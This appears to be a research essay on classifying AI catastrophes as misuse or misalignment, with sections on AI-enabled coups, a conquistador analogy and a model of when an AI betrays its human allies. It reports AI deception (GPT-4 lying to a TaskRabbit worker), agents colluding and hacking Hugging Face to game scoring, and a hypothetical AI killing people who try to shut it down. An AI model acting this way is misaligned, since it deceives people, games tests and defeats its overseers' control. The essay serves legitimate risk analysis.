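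The general comes to depend on the AI as the alliance goes on. At first the AI needs him, but he could manage without it. Then he lets it run the supply lines, because it does this better than his officers. He lets it choose which officers to promote, and eventually it takes over jobs from the officers themselves. Each step makes the coup more likely to succeed and leaves fewer people who could switch the AI off. Forethought points out that this doesn't stop when the leader has won, since a ruler could replace even his closest human allies with AI. He would have a reason to do so, because human allies can plot against him, but he would then have no people left to help him if the AI stopped obeying.

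Finnveden argued in the same discussion that an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The leader has to trust the AI to carry out the seizure. Normally people would oversee a system with that much power, but most people oppose the coup, so the leader can't easily recruit them without risking exposure. A plotter may have only five people he can trust to inspect the AI, whereas a government that deploys military AI legally can employ thousands.

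A plotter will also do other things that would help a misaligned AI. To hide the plan, the plotter may train systems to deceive auditors, put one company's AI throughout the army, and follow advice that no independent expert has examined. A careful plotter could avoid some of these risks, for example by testing the systems for longer, but longer testing increases the chance that somebody reveals the plan.

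Finnveden also concluded from this that an AI that could have taken a country for itself but gave it to the coup leader had probably been aligned fairly well by its makers, so a later takeover by the AI would be less likely. Another participant replied that a misaligned AI might hand over power only because it still found people useful, and might go on using them while it became stronger.

As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks before the coup that the AI is equally likely to be aligned with the leader or misaligned. An aligned AI always hands over power. If a misaligned AI would do so only 20 percent of the time, seeing a handover reduces the chance that the AI is misaligned from 50 percent to about 17 percent. But if a misaligned AI would hand over power 80 percent of the time, because a human ruler is convenient for dealing with other countries, the chance falls only to about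 44 percent, and the general could have learned very little from his eight peaceful months in office.

After the alliance seizes power, the AI might keep the agreement, either because it gains by doing so or because it values keeping promises. It might remove its allies, openly or by killing them in a way that looks natural. Or it might leave the leader in office but make all the decisions itself, which Finnveden notes is hard to classify as either a human or an AI takeover. The leader may not know which of these has happened, particularly if the AI also writes the reports the leader receives.

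### The conquistadors and their allies

History has few examples of a small, capable group of outsiders taking over a society with local help. The best known come from the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the 16th century. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses them to argue that an AI would not need godlike powers or most of the world's resources to take over.

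Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. For a time he governed the capital, Tenochtitlán, through its captive emperor, but its people rebelled and drove him out. The city of Tlaxcala, which had been considering its own revolt, took in his defeated army. When Cortés attacked Tenochtitlán again in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. The Spaniards made up between 0.5 and 1.2 percent of the force that won the war.

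Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He came to a meeting with the emperor promising peace and captured him there. He gave orders through the emperor for months, then killed him and allied with some Inca generals. The Spaniards next installed Manco Inca as a puppet ruler. Manco escaped, raised a rebellion and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital, Cuzco.

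By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized a string of strategic ports in the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually fought with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and with local allies whom Kokotajlo considers crucial to his success. In several battles his opponents had more cannons than he did. No plague or civil war helped him, so his case helps answer the objection that the conquests in America depended entirely on disease. Kokotajlo added a warning about disease to his essay after readers raised the issue, but withdrew it after reading three histories of the subject.

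He suggests imagining a war between people and other people who have AI advisers, rather than between people and robots. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge and use the people who obey them to suppress those who don't. This is close to what happened in Mexico, where the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

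The few hundred Europeans popularly credited with defeating a continent had local allies, and Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the search for such allies as a standard procedure of Spanish conquest. Many of the rival peoples of Mexico, Guatemala and Peru were looking for allies too. Two Maya groups in highland Guatemala sent ambassadors to Mexico City before any Spanish army came to their country. Restall thinks Manco's siege of Cuzco in 1536 would probably have wiped out Pizarro's forces if they had not had Andean allies, whose number grew from under 1,000 to over 4,000 as some of Manco's brothers changed sides.

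The Tlaxcalans saw the Spaniards as useful foreigners with good weapons who could help defeat an old enemy, much as the general sees his AI system. The local side had nearly all the soldiers, but this didn't protect it afterwards, because those soldiers belonged to peoples who distrusted one another more than they distrusted the Spaniards.

Some of the Spaniards' allies fared better than others. In Guatemala, the Spaniards used the Maya groups against each other through the 1520s and sometimes attacked their own allies. Tlaxcala kept a favored status and was treated better after the conquest. A likely reason is that the Spaniards still needed local people to help them rule, so a group that did this work was more useful to them as a partner than as an enemy. The Spaniards did not at first speak the languages, so they left much of the existing order in place and ruled through local nobles,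 who collected tribute and organized labor for them.

These cases are weak evidence about how likely an AI takeover is. They were successes, whereas the Spaniards never controlled all of Yucatán, where they found only small and often unreliable partners. The conquerors were also humans who needed food, servants and mine workers. But the cases are good evidence that a much smaller party can end up in control of an alliance, and that how it then treats its allies depends on whether it still needs them.

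In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could keep itself going and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is nearly here, while Lee thinks it might never come. If it never comes, an AI in power would always have to keep some people alive and working. That would protect workers such as power-plant engineers more than the general, since the AI could depend on humanity without depending on him.

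### When betrayal pays

In a simple model of whether an AI would betray its human allies, everything the alliance stands to control has a value of 1. The AI has promised its allies a share s, so it gets 1 − s if it keeps the bargain. If it betrays them, it gets everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of p. An AI that cares only about the average amount it gets will therefore betray them when p is greater than 1 − s.

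If the AI has promised its allies a tenth, betraying them benefits the AI only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. If it has promised them a thousandth, the chance must be above 99.9 percent. Allies with a smaller share are therefore safer, because the AI would be risking its own much larger share to gain theirs.

Coup leaders usually want far more than a thousandth of what the coup wins. If a leader expects to control nine-tenths, the AI is left with a tenth and can expect to gain more by betraying the leader whenever its chance of success is above 10 percent. The general plans to keep everything because he doesn't think the AI wants anything. Unless his rule happens to serve the AI's aims, the AI gains nothing by staying loyal, and its only reason to spare him is to wait for a better moment to betray him.

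The chance that a betrayal would succeed also changes with time. Suppose that an AI has promised its allies a tenth, and that this chance is 60 percent in the first month after the coup, 85 percent in the fourth and 95 percent in the eighth. The AI cooperates for months because betrayal really would be a bad bet, then removes its allies in the eighth month, though its aims have not changed. Its allies could have studied its good behavior for the first six months without learning what it would do later.

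Betrayal may come sooner if the AI doubts that its allies will keep the bargain. Let q be the chance that it receives its share. Loyalty is then worth q(1 − s), so if the allies' share, s, is 10 percent and q is 70 percent, the threshold for betrayal falls from 90 percent to 63 percent. A general who talks about retraining the system after the coup gives it a reason to act first. So does a rival company that is about to release a better system, because the AI may expect its allies to replace it.

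Losses caused by the betrayal have the opposite effect. If a successful betrayal destroys a fraction c of what there is to win, through fighting or damage to factories, the AI gains from betrayal only if p(1 − c) is greater than 1 − s. With a share of a tenth and a loss of a twentieth, the required chance of success rises to about 95 percent. When the loss is as large as the allies' share, the AI gains nothing from betrayal even if it is certain to succeed. Allies who ask for a thousandth would be safe from an AI that expected to destroy more than a thousandth of the economy in getting rid of them.

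A comment under *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* adapts an argument that economists make about war. It points out that war usually leaves rational parties worse off than trade or compromise would, even when they want entirely different things, so AI systems would tend to make deals with people. The argument is good as long as both sides can fight back and have adequate information about each other. It is weaker once the AI runs the army, because the AI could then remove a general in his sleep without fighting a war and with almost no losses.

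Concern for its reputation can help deter an AI from betraying an ally. An AI that still needs the help of other generals will hesitate to murder the first, since the others may hear of it. This protects allies early on, when the AI has many people left to recruit, but not the last ally whose help it needs. It also works only if others would find out about the betrayal. The Guatemalan wars suggest that even known betrayals may not put off new allies, because each group had a neighbor that it feared more.

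A binding commitment would protect the general better, but only if it still binds the AI once the AI is the strongest party. A written contract needs an independent court to enforce it, and the general has just abolished the courts' independence. He could lower p by keeping some weapons that the AI can't operate in the hands of officers who would use them if anything happened to him. But he would then have to trust those officers, and he turned to AI to avoid doing that.

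People also can't count on several AI systems to hold one another to their promises. A comment under *Why not wait on AI risk* compares this hope to a Native American nation expecting protection from the laws and alliances that European states used to keep peace with one another. Those states fought each other constantly, yet still divided up other continents among themselves more or less peacefully.

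The threshold also depends on the AI's attitude to risk. The simple rule assumes that the AI values twice as much control twice as highly. An AI might instead value each additional share of control less than the one before, as many people value their second million less than their first. If the value of control rises as its square root, the threshold is the square root of 1 − s. Another AI might care most about the last share of control, for instance because its project needs nearly all the available energy. If value rises as the square of control, the threshold is (1 − s)².

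| Share promised to the allies | Value in proportion to control | Value rises as the square root | Value rises as the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 50% | 71% | 25% |
| A tenth | 90% | 95% | 81% |
| A hundredth | 99% | 99.5% | 98% |
| A thousandth | 99.9% | 99.95% | 99.8% |

The AI's attitude to risk changes the answer a great deal if its share is a half, but hardly at all if its share is small. Some AI systems would not fit the table. An AI that could do everything it wanted with a tenth of the world's resources would have no reason to betray an ally who left it that much. An AI whose goal was impossible as long as anyone else held power would take any chance to betray its ally, unless it expected a better one later.

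This analysis matters less if the AI is overwhelmingly powerful. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that the classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over easily, and that the AI's choices are more complicated if it could not. If p is 99.99 percent, even the ally who asked for a thousandth is in danger. The model is therefore most useful when an AI is strong enough to be worth allying with but could still lose. Nobody can measure p precisely during that period, but an assessor can see what raises it, such as handing the AI another weapons factory or dismissing the last engineers who understand how the system works.

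### Evidence so far

No well-documented case shows people and a misaligned AI helping each other to gain power. There are cases that resemble parts of an alliance.

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes a test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA. The researchers had set up the test and operated the website for the model. The case is evidence that an AI can get human help by lying, and the man's agent would have needed such help to make a pathogen. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could form an alliance with a general, because the worker did one small job for a fee without knowing what it was for.

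People have also campaigned to keep a model available. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing GPT-4o as a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. The protesters used legal means to keep a product they liked. They did not have to believe that the model had a plan, and their success is not evidence that it had one. But an AI that aimed to stay in operation would benefit from such loyalty, and these users became loyal without anyone offering them power or money.

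No alliance between a person and a misaligned AI has been recorded, but this is more reassuring about people who would knowingly join one than about people who would help a misaligned AI without realizing it. Someone who makes a deal with an AI may leave messages about it or try to recruit friends. An official who takes more and more advice from an AI system, and gives it more and more to do, is hard to distinguish from any other official with a good assistant.

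## Choosing a rule for classifying a mixed case

Even an investigator who knows exactly what the general and his AI system each did may not know whether to call the result misuse or misalignment. Writers on AI risk classify such cases in at least three ways, by whose wishes the outcome served, by who started the events, or by who was in control when the harm happened. Richard Ngo has proposed dropping the distinction. The choice of rule matters because it changes how most mixed cases are classified, including the case of the man with the grudge.

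### Whose wishes the outcome served

Grace examines definitions that classify an outcome by what the people and the AI wanted. An outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, and misalignment if the AI wanted it but its human creators did not. It is an accident if it happened through error and the people in power did not want it.

Classifying a case by whether the people who switched on the AI wanted the deaths is close to how people judge one another, since most people think deliberate harm is worse than careless harm. It also clears up a common misunderstanding by separating intended deaths from unintended ones. In the discussion under *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant complains that newcomers assume any talk of AI killing everyone must be about villains, even after hearing 25 times that it isn't.

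Grace thinks the definitions are less helpful for particular scenarios, and gives an example without a villain. Bob runs a business and is considering buying an AI system that plans business strategy. Many companies have such systems because they are profitable, but in the long run the systems gather resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob's business will thrive with the system and struggle without it. He suspects that if this continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. He probably buys one anyway, just as companies run gas-powered vehicles even when their managers sincerely expect climate change to be a catastrophe in the distant future.

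Eventually the AI systems put all the resources in the universe into many thriving 21st-century businesses, and the future is worthless. The outcome satisfies the AI systems' strange values, so it looks like misalignment. But it also looks like misuse, because it happens only when people like Bob knowingly choose it, and Bob prefers it to a glorious human future in which his business does worse. It may be an accident from the point of view of the legislators and the technology's makers, who let the decision fall to Bob.

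Grace concludes that it does not necessarily make sense to trace an outcome to one party's values. The technology gave Bob and the AI an option that was better for both of them but worse for the rest of the world, and they chose it together. The outcome required both Bob's misuse and the AI's misalignment.

Grace's conclusion that both parties were necessary is true of all the Bobs together but not of any one of them. If Bob alone had refused, a competitor would have bought the system and the future would have been much the same. Shah and colleagues have a separate category, structural risks, for harm that nobody could have prevented by changing only one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Bob's case fits this category well, but the general's does not, because it required one particular man and one particular system. Grace's conclusion therefore applies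 more exactly to the general than to her own example, although businesses like Bob's are far more common than coups.

The rule also depends on what counts as wanting a catastrophe. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit. Calling the resulting catastrophe misuse suggests that someone wanted it, and calling it an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it.

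The definition used here counts knowingly accepted harm as misuse, which settles how to classify Bob's case but not how much risk a person has to accept. Suppose the head of an AI company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its next model will kill everyone, and trains it anyway. If the model does, it would be odd to call the catastrophe misuse in the same sense as the man's epidemic, but also odd to treat the executive as a bystander. Anyone using this definition should set a threshold beforehand, such as requiring that the person thought the harm more likely than not.

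### Who started it

Hendrycks and colleagues put deliberate release under malicious use, which suggests a different rule. A case is misuse if it began with a person knowingly doing wrong, whatever the AI did later. Shah and colleagues also count deliberate release as misuse, but for a practical reason. They expect defenses against people who deliberately create an uncontrolled AI to resemble defenses against terrorists who use AI to develop weapons more than they resemble defenses against an AI that escapes control without anyone intending it.

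The beginning is often the best time to prevent a release. A company can turn away the man with the grudge on the first day, but a year later nobody may know where all the copies of his agent are. The early evidence may also be clearer. A detective can read the man's rental contract and first instruction in an afternoon, whereas records of what the agent did afterwards may be scattered across thousands of machines.

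An alliance may not have a clear beginning. The coup seems to start with the general, because he asked for a plan to take the capital. But if the AI had spent the previous six months choosing which reports reached his desk, and had picked those that made the government look weak and his rivals disloyal, the idea would have been partly the AI's. An investigator could go back further, to the minister who bought the AI or the training that gave it its aims. The rule needs a stopping point, and the most workable one is probably the first act that a person knew to be wrong.

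Another participant in the same discussion argues that if somebody tries to become dictator but fails to align the AI, the result is an accident. On this view, the person's intent doesn't matter if they are completely unable to carry it out, because events will look much like any other accident. The argument is good if somebody else would soon have built the same AI and lost control of it, but poor in the case of the man with the grudge, because without him nobody would have started the agent.

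### Who was in control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This suggests a rule that ignores motives and classifies a case as misuse if some person controlled the AI when the harm happened, and as misalignment if nobody did.

This rule is the most useful one in an emergency. If a person still controls the AI, the police can arrest that person, or a government can offer them a deal. Arresting the man with the grudge wouldn't stop his agent, because he can't call it back.

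The drawback is that the man's agent counts as misaligned, which is an odd word for an agent that does exactly what its user told it to do. "Loss of control" would be a more accurate name, but a forecaster with one column for misuse and one for misalignment has to put the case in one of them.

Control can also mean being able to steer an AI or being able to stop it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes loss of control as developers losing the ability to reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. By that standard, a company loses control of an agent that ignores its instructions, even if someone can shut the agent down a minute later. By the standard of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the company has not lost control, because it can easily regain it.

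Some researchers grade cases rather than give a yes-or-no answer. A 2025 scheme, summarized in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, grades them by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. Mild harm that is easy to interrupt is only a deviation. Severe harm is a bounded loss of control if people can easily interrupt it and a strict loss of control if they can't.

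It can be hard to tell who is in control even while events are happening. In the third month after the coup, the general gave orders and the AI carried them out. Whether he controlled it depends on what it would have done if he had ordered it to shut down, which its obedience to other orders doesn't show. Who is in control may also change during a single case. If the general could still have stopped the AI on the night of the coup, any deaths that night were misuse under this rule, while his own death eight months later was misalignment.

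### Ngo's proposal to drop the distinction

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo notes that the speakers at the event disagreed about whether there are three or four types of AI risk, but all included misuse and misalignment. He argues that researchers should abandon the distinction between these two because it is not very useful for either technical work or governance.

He thinks that someone who tries hard to prevent misuse will also do much of the technical work needed to prevent misalignment. Companies monitor their models to catch misalignment and their users to catch misuse, but the monitoring systems overlap. For both problems, testers look for inputs that radically change what a model does. Such an input could be a situation that leads a misaligned model to stop behaving well, or a secret signal that activates a saboteur's backdoor and makes the model misbehave.

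Ngo similarly regards jailbreaks and hidden messages between AI systems as the same technical problem with different senders. A jailbreak is an input, usually from a human, that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. AI systems might also send each other messages concealed in ordinary-looking text, and one of these could lead the receiving system to do something bad.

Ngo argues that, for governance, the size and position of the wrongdoer often matter more than whether it is human. He points out that militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss them as something terrorists might build with openly released AI. The threat from terrorists is a reason to restrict such releases. But states will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so a person mainly worried about states might want more open models, to help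 everyone else defend themselves. A misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is also a very different threat from one that a company has deployed to a million people, or one in use throughout a major military.

Ngo therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs trying to gain power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. The term applies whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, even if nobody knows which, and he thinks most technical and governance work can be done without knowing. He says he has no clear classification of coalitions, but that they range from small to large. People who worry about small ones fear that AI will spread too widely, while people who worry about large ones fear that too few organizations will control it. He suggests that American Democrats may lean toward the first fear and Republicans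 toward the second, and he wants a framework that covers both so that AI safety does not split along party lines.

The proposal fits the general's coup well. A loyal minister trying to stop it that night would have had to disconnect the drones and hold the capital, whether the general or the AI was in charge. For eight months afterwards, even the general could not have correctly identified who was leading the coalition.

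Intentions still matter for deterrence, blame and prediction. A government can deter a general by threatening him with prison, or win him over with a pardon. Neither will have much effect on a coalition whose AI is in charge and no longer needs the general. To make a useful threat or offer, the government would have to know what the AI wanted and whether the government had the power to provide or destroy it.

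Courts also need to know what each person intended and knew. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* objects to the word "accident" because it absolves developers who should have known better. Commenters on the post reply that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing, and that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. We can therefore label a case without settling who is responsible. But investigators could not assign responsibility fairly without asking what each party wanted.

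A coalition led by a human and one led by an AI may also behave alike during a coup but very differently later. A human dictator grows old, has rivals and needs a population to rule, but an AI whose goal is to build as many factories as possible may have none of these constraints. Forecasting misuse also requires different evidence from forecasting misalignment. The number of people who would release a dangerous agent depends on grudges, beliefs and access to models, whereas the frequency of misaligned AI depends largely on how companies train it.

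On the technical side, Ngo's view conflicts with that of Shah and colleagues, who separate misuse from misalignment because the defenses differ. Both are partly right. The same monitoring system may catch a malicious user and a misbehaving model, but vetting customers does nothing about a model that learned the wrong goal in training. Ngo's argument is therefore stronger for detecting a coalition than for deciding how to prevent or respond to one.

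### Two published sets of categories

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the AI system knowingly causing such harm. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias that a model has picked up like an instinct. Their other two areas are structural risks and mistakes. In a mistake, the AI doesn't know that its actions will lead to harm the developer didn't intend.

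Read literally, the definitions of misuse and misalignment overlap. The man with the grudge told his agent to kill, so his case is misuse. If the agent knew that its developer would object, it is also misalignment. Shah and colleagues also distinguish the two by who the adversary is, which gives a way to choose: the user is the adversary in misuse, and the AI is in misalignment. The man is clearly an adversary, but it is less clear whether an agent that faithfully obeys him is one too.

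The definitions also leave out cases where the head of an AI company orders the company's model to help with a coup. If the head decides what the developer intends, neither the head nor the model is acting against the developer's intent. Forethought's scenario of a chief executive who has AI built with secret loyalties is one such case. Such cases would be misuse under any of the rules based on wishes, beginnings or control.

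The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into three categories, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* summarizes as malicious use (someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm), malfunctions (AI fails or operates outside its intended parameters), and systemic risks (broader harms to society). Loss of control comes under malfunctions. It requires an AI to have sufficient capabilities, an inclination to use them to undermine control, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. That inclination could come from a human instruction or from misalignment.

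The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* distinguished passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand over important decisions to AI because they trust it or have to keep up with competitors. In the active kind, the AI undermines human control, either because someone designed or instructed it to or without anyone intending it. Shah and colleagues split up loss of control, assigning the intentional active kind to misuse, the unintentional active kind to misalignment, and the passive kind to structural risks. This is why they classify a deliberate release as misuse, while the 2026 edition classifies it as a malfunction.

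Both documents discuss mixed cases without using that term. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that recruits a malicious person, and they suggest that future work should consider defenses designed for such combinations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is very uncertain how many people have motives to direct an AI to undermine control. Its discussion of loss of control does not cover an AI that recruits a malicious person.

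According to the *International AI Safety Report*, by early 2025 researchers had paid the most attention to active loss of control that nobody intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, from October 2026, covers only cases that no human intended. Treating its findings as an estimate of all loss of control would leave out every deliberate release.

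### Five invented cases

The differences between the rules are easiest to see in short cases:

- A man tells an agent to destroy a country's power grid and keeps no way to stop it. The agent does exactly what he asked.
- A woman sets up an agent to earn money through small frauds. It escapes her control and cuts off a city's water to collect a ransom, and people die.
- An engineer who thinks a model deserves its freedom smuggles it out of a laboratory. He expects no harm, but the model has aims of its own and later kills people who try to shut it down.
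- A faction of officers takes power with the help of an AI, without knowing its real aims. The AI then removes them and rules alone.
- A coup leader takes power with an AI that obeys him, and rules for 30 years.

The table classifies the worst harm in each case. The last column lists the members of the misaligned coalition because Ngo's approach does not label harms as misuse or misalignment.

| Case | Whose wishes it served | Who started it | Who was in control | Ngo's coalition |
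|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient agent told to destroy | Misuse | Misuse | Misalignment | The man and his agent |
| Money-making agent that escapes | Misalignment | Misuse | Misalignment | The woman and her agent, until it escapes |
| Model freed by a sympathizer | Misalignment | Misuse | Misalignment | The engineer and the model, if helping it escape counts as seeking power |
| Discarded faction | Misalignment | Misuse | Misalignment | The officers and the AI, until it removes them |
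| Coup leader who keeps power | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse | The leader and his AI |

The coup leader's case is not mixed, because he stays in control, and any sensible rule should classify it as misuse. The other four cases all count as misuse under the rule based on who started it and as misalignment under the rule based on control. This follows almost directly from the definition of a mixed case, because the human wrongdoer usually acts first. Choosing either rule therefore largely settles the answer in advance. Only the rule based on wishes divides the mixed cases between misuse and misalignment.

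That rule also needs the most information about what people were thinking. If the engineer expected the model to kill people and thought its freedom was worth their lives, the deaths served his aims as well as the model's, and the case is both misuse and misalignment. The officers' case is also both if they knew the AI's aims and took the risk that they could outwit it. The woman's frauds are misuse however the investigator classifies the deaths, so her case may need two entries.

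New facts can also change the entries in the other columns. If the model persuaded the engineer to free it with a false story about its suffering, the case arguably began with the AI. If the coup leader could not have overruled his AI during the last 20 years of his reign, he was not in control for most of it, even though he kept his title.

An assessor who must give a single label should choose the rule that suits the purpose of the classification. Otherwise, it is better to record separately whether a person wanted or knowingly accepted the harm and whether anyone controlled the AI when the harm happened. Someone else can then apply any of the rules to the record without repeating the investigation.

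### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that relied on its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded with a few.

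Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers chose the targets, misled the model about the purpose of its tasks, and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. This was misuse under each of the three rules that give a label, because the hackers wanted the outcome, started the campaign and kept control of it. It would look like an attack by an AI only under a rule based on who did most of the work. In Ngo's terms, it was the work of a coalition with humans in charge.

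The campaign was also not a deliberate release, because the hackers kept control of the system, reviewing its work and giving it further direction at various points. They had reason to check its work, since it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The campaign also depended on Anthropic's service, and the company banned the hackers' accounts as it identified them over the following ten days. It would have been a release only if the hackers had run a model outside any company's control and left it to continue without them.

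### The Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

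Many of the agents had been stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it. They believed it would check whether they had found their answers in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

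Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. That fits Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment, in which an AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were cheating on a test, and there is no sign that they sought power for its own sake.

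No person wanted the attack, and OpenAI counts it among "dangerous actions that no human directed". A person started the test for a legitimate purpose, but the agents started the wrongdoing. The incident was therefore misalignment under both the rule based on what people wanted and the rule based on who started the wrongdoing. The incident does not fit Ngo's definition well, because the coalition had no human members and was pursuing a better score.

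The rule based on control gives a less certain answer. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described "uncontrolled AI agents" that had acted against instructions. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far, but also discusses an article whose headline denied that the models had gone "rogue". Nobody was steering the agents toward Hugging Face, so OpenAI had lost control if control means being able to predict and direct them. But this was not a loss of control by the standard of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI began stopping the remaining test runs on July 19, after a security alert, and could do so without extreme cost.

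The incident was not a deliberate release either. OpenAI started the agents on purpose, but it intended to keep them isolated and could still end their runs.

Whether the OpenAI case was mixed depends on what people at the company knew. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport argues that giving AI agents powerful hacking tools and letting them run for days without monitoring is "spectacularly negligent". Knowingly accepting the harm would make the case misuse, but negligence alone does not. OpenAI reports that one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who responded to a security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

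If managers had foreseen an attack on an outside company and continued the tests, the incident would have involved human wrongdoers as well as misaligned AI. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that they did, but OpenAI was describing its own conduct. METR's inquiry could not settle the question because it covered the agents' behavior, mostly between July 7 and 13, and not OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident.

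## How pessimists about alignment classify these cases

The label for the OpenAI incident depended partly on what managers knew, but alignment pessimists care much less about what people knew or wanted. They think that once an AI is far more capable than humans, the intentions of whoever built, released or allied with it will have almost no effect on the outcome. They would therefore classify the cases of the man with the grudge and the general as misalignment if the AI systems involved were that capable.

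This classification is an inference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the best-known pessimists work, discusses neither deliberate release nor human-AI alliances in its main statement of its case. What its researchers say about superintelligence in general supports the following argument:

1. Nobody can make a superintelligence built with anything like present methods pursue a goal of their choosing.
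2. The wishes of a person who releases such an AI, or allies with it, therefore don't decide what it ends up doing.
3. That person is at most a trigger, who sets the AI going, or an instrument, who does work that the AI can't yet do for itself.
4. A catastrophe belongs under whatever decided its outcome, so this one is misalignment.

The first three steps are claims about the world, but the fourth is a classification rule. Someone could accept the first three and still call the case misuse because a person started it.

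### What the pessimists have written

MIRI's *The Problem* supports the first step by distinguishing outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal for an AI, from inner alignment, which means getting any particular goal into it at all. MIRI compares failures of outer alignment to stories in which a wish comes true with terrible results, and failures of inner alignment to summoning a demon that doesn't do what you say. It expects inner alignment to fail, and argues that developers are extremely far from being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence.

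MIRI's reason is that training shapes how a system behaves but gives developers no way to instill a chosen goal or check that the system has it. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to like sugar and fat and invented junk food. Testing doesn't solve the problem, because a system that would seize power if it could has a strong reason to behave well until it can. The Hugging Face incident fits only part of this account, because the pessimists' argument is about systems that nobody can switch off, and OpenAI could still switch off its agents.

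The first step applies only to AI built with something like today's methods. When Soares was asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, he specified "anything remotely like modern methods." MIRI thinks better methods are possible in principle but could take several generations of researchers to find. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at over 90 percent if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander guesses that MIRI's figure is around 95 to 99 percent and puts his own below 25 percent.

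Pessimists state the second step explicitly. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it makes no difference whether "good guys" or "bad guys" build superintelligence, and that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". The page is a reply to people who want a responsible group to win the race, so it emphasizes that good intentions won't save anyone. Applied to the general, the same argument would imply that his bad intentions don't make the outcome any worse.

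MIRI similarly argues that whoever builds an ordinary powerful technology has it and can use it against rivals, whereas with an artificial superintelligence (ASI), "the ASI has you." Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction whether China or the United States created it. They belong to MIRI's technical governance team and speak for it rather than for the whole institute. Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on the conquistadors, considers a future in which a handful of AI minds decide almost everything. In an interview presented by Luisa Rodriguez, he says that "right now, nobody" would choose those minds' values, because alignment remains unsolved.

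The fourth step matches the way many people talk about AI risk online. They say "misaligned AI" whenever the AI is the main agent. If an AI persuades someone to carry out its plan without examining the details closely, they call that misaligned AI, even if a human performed every physical act.

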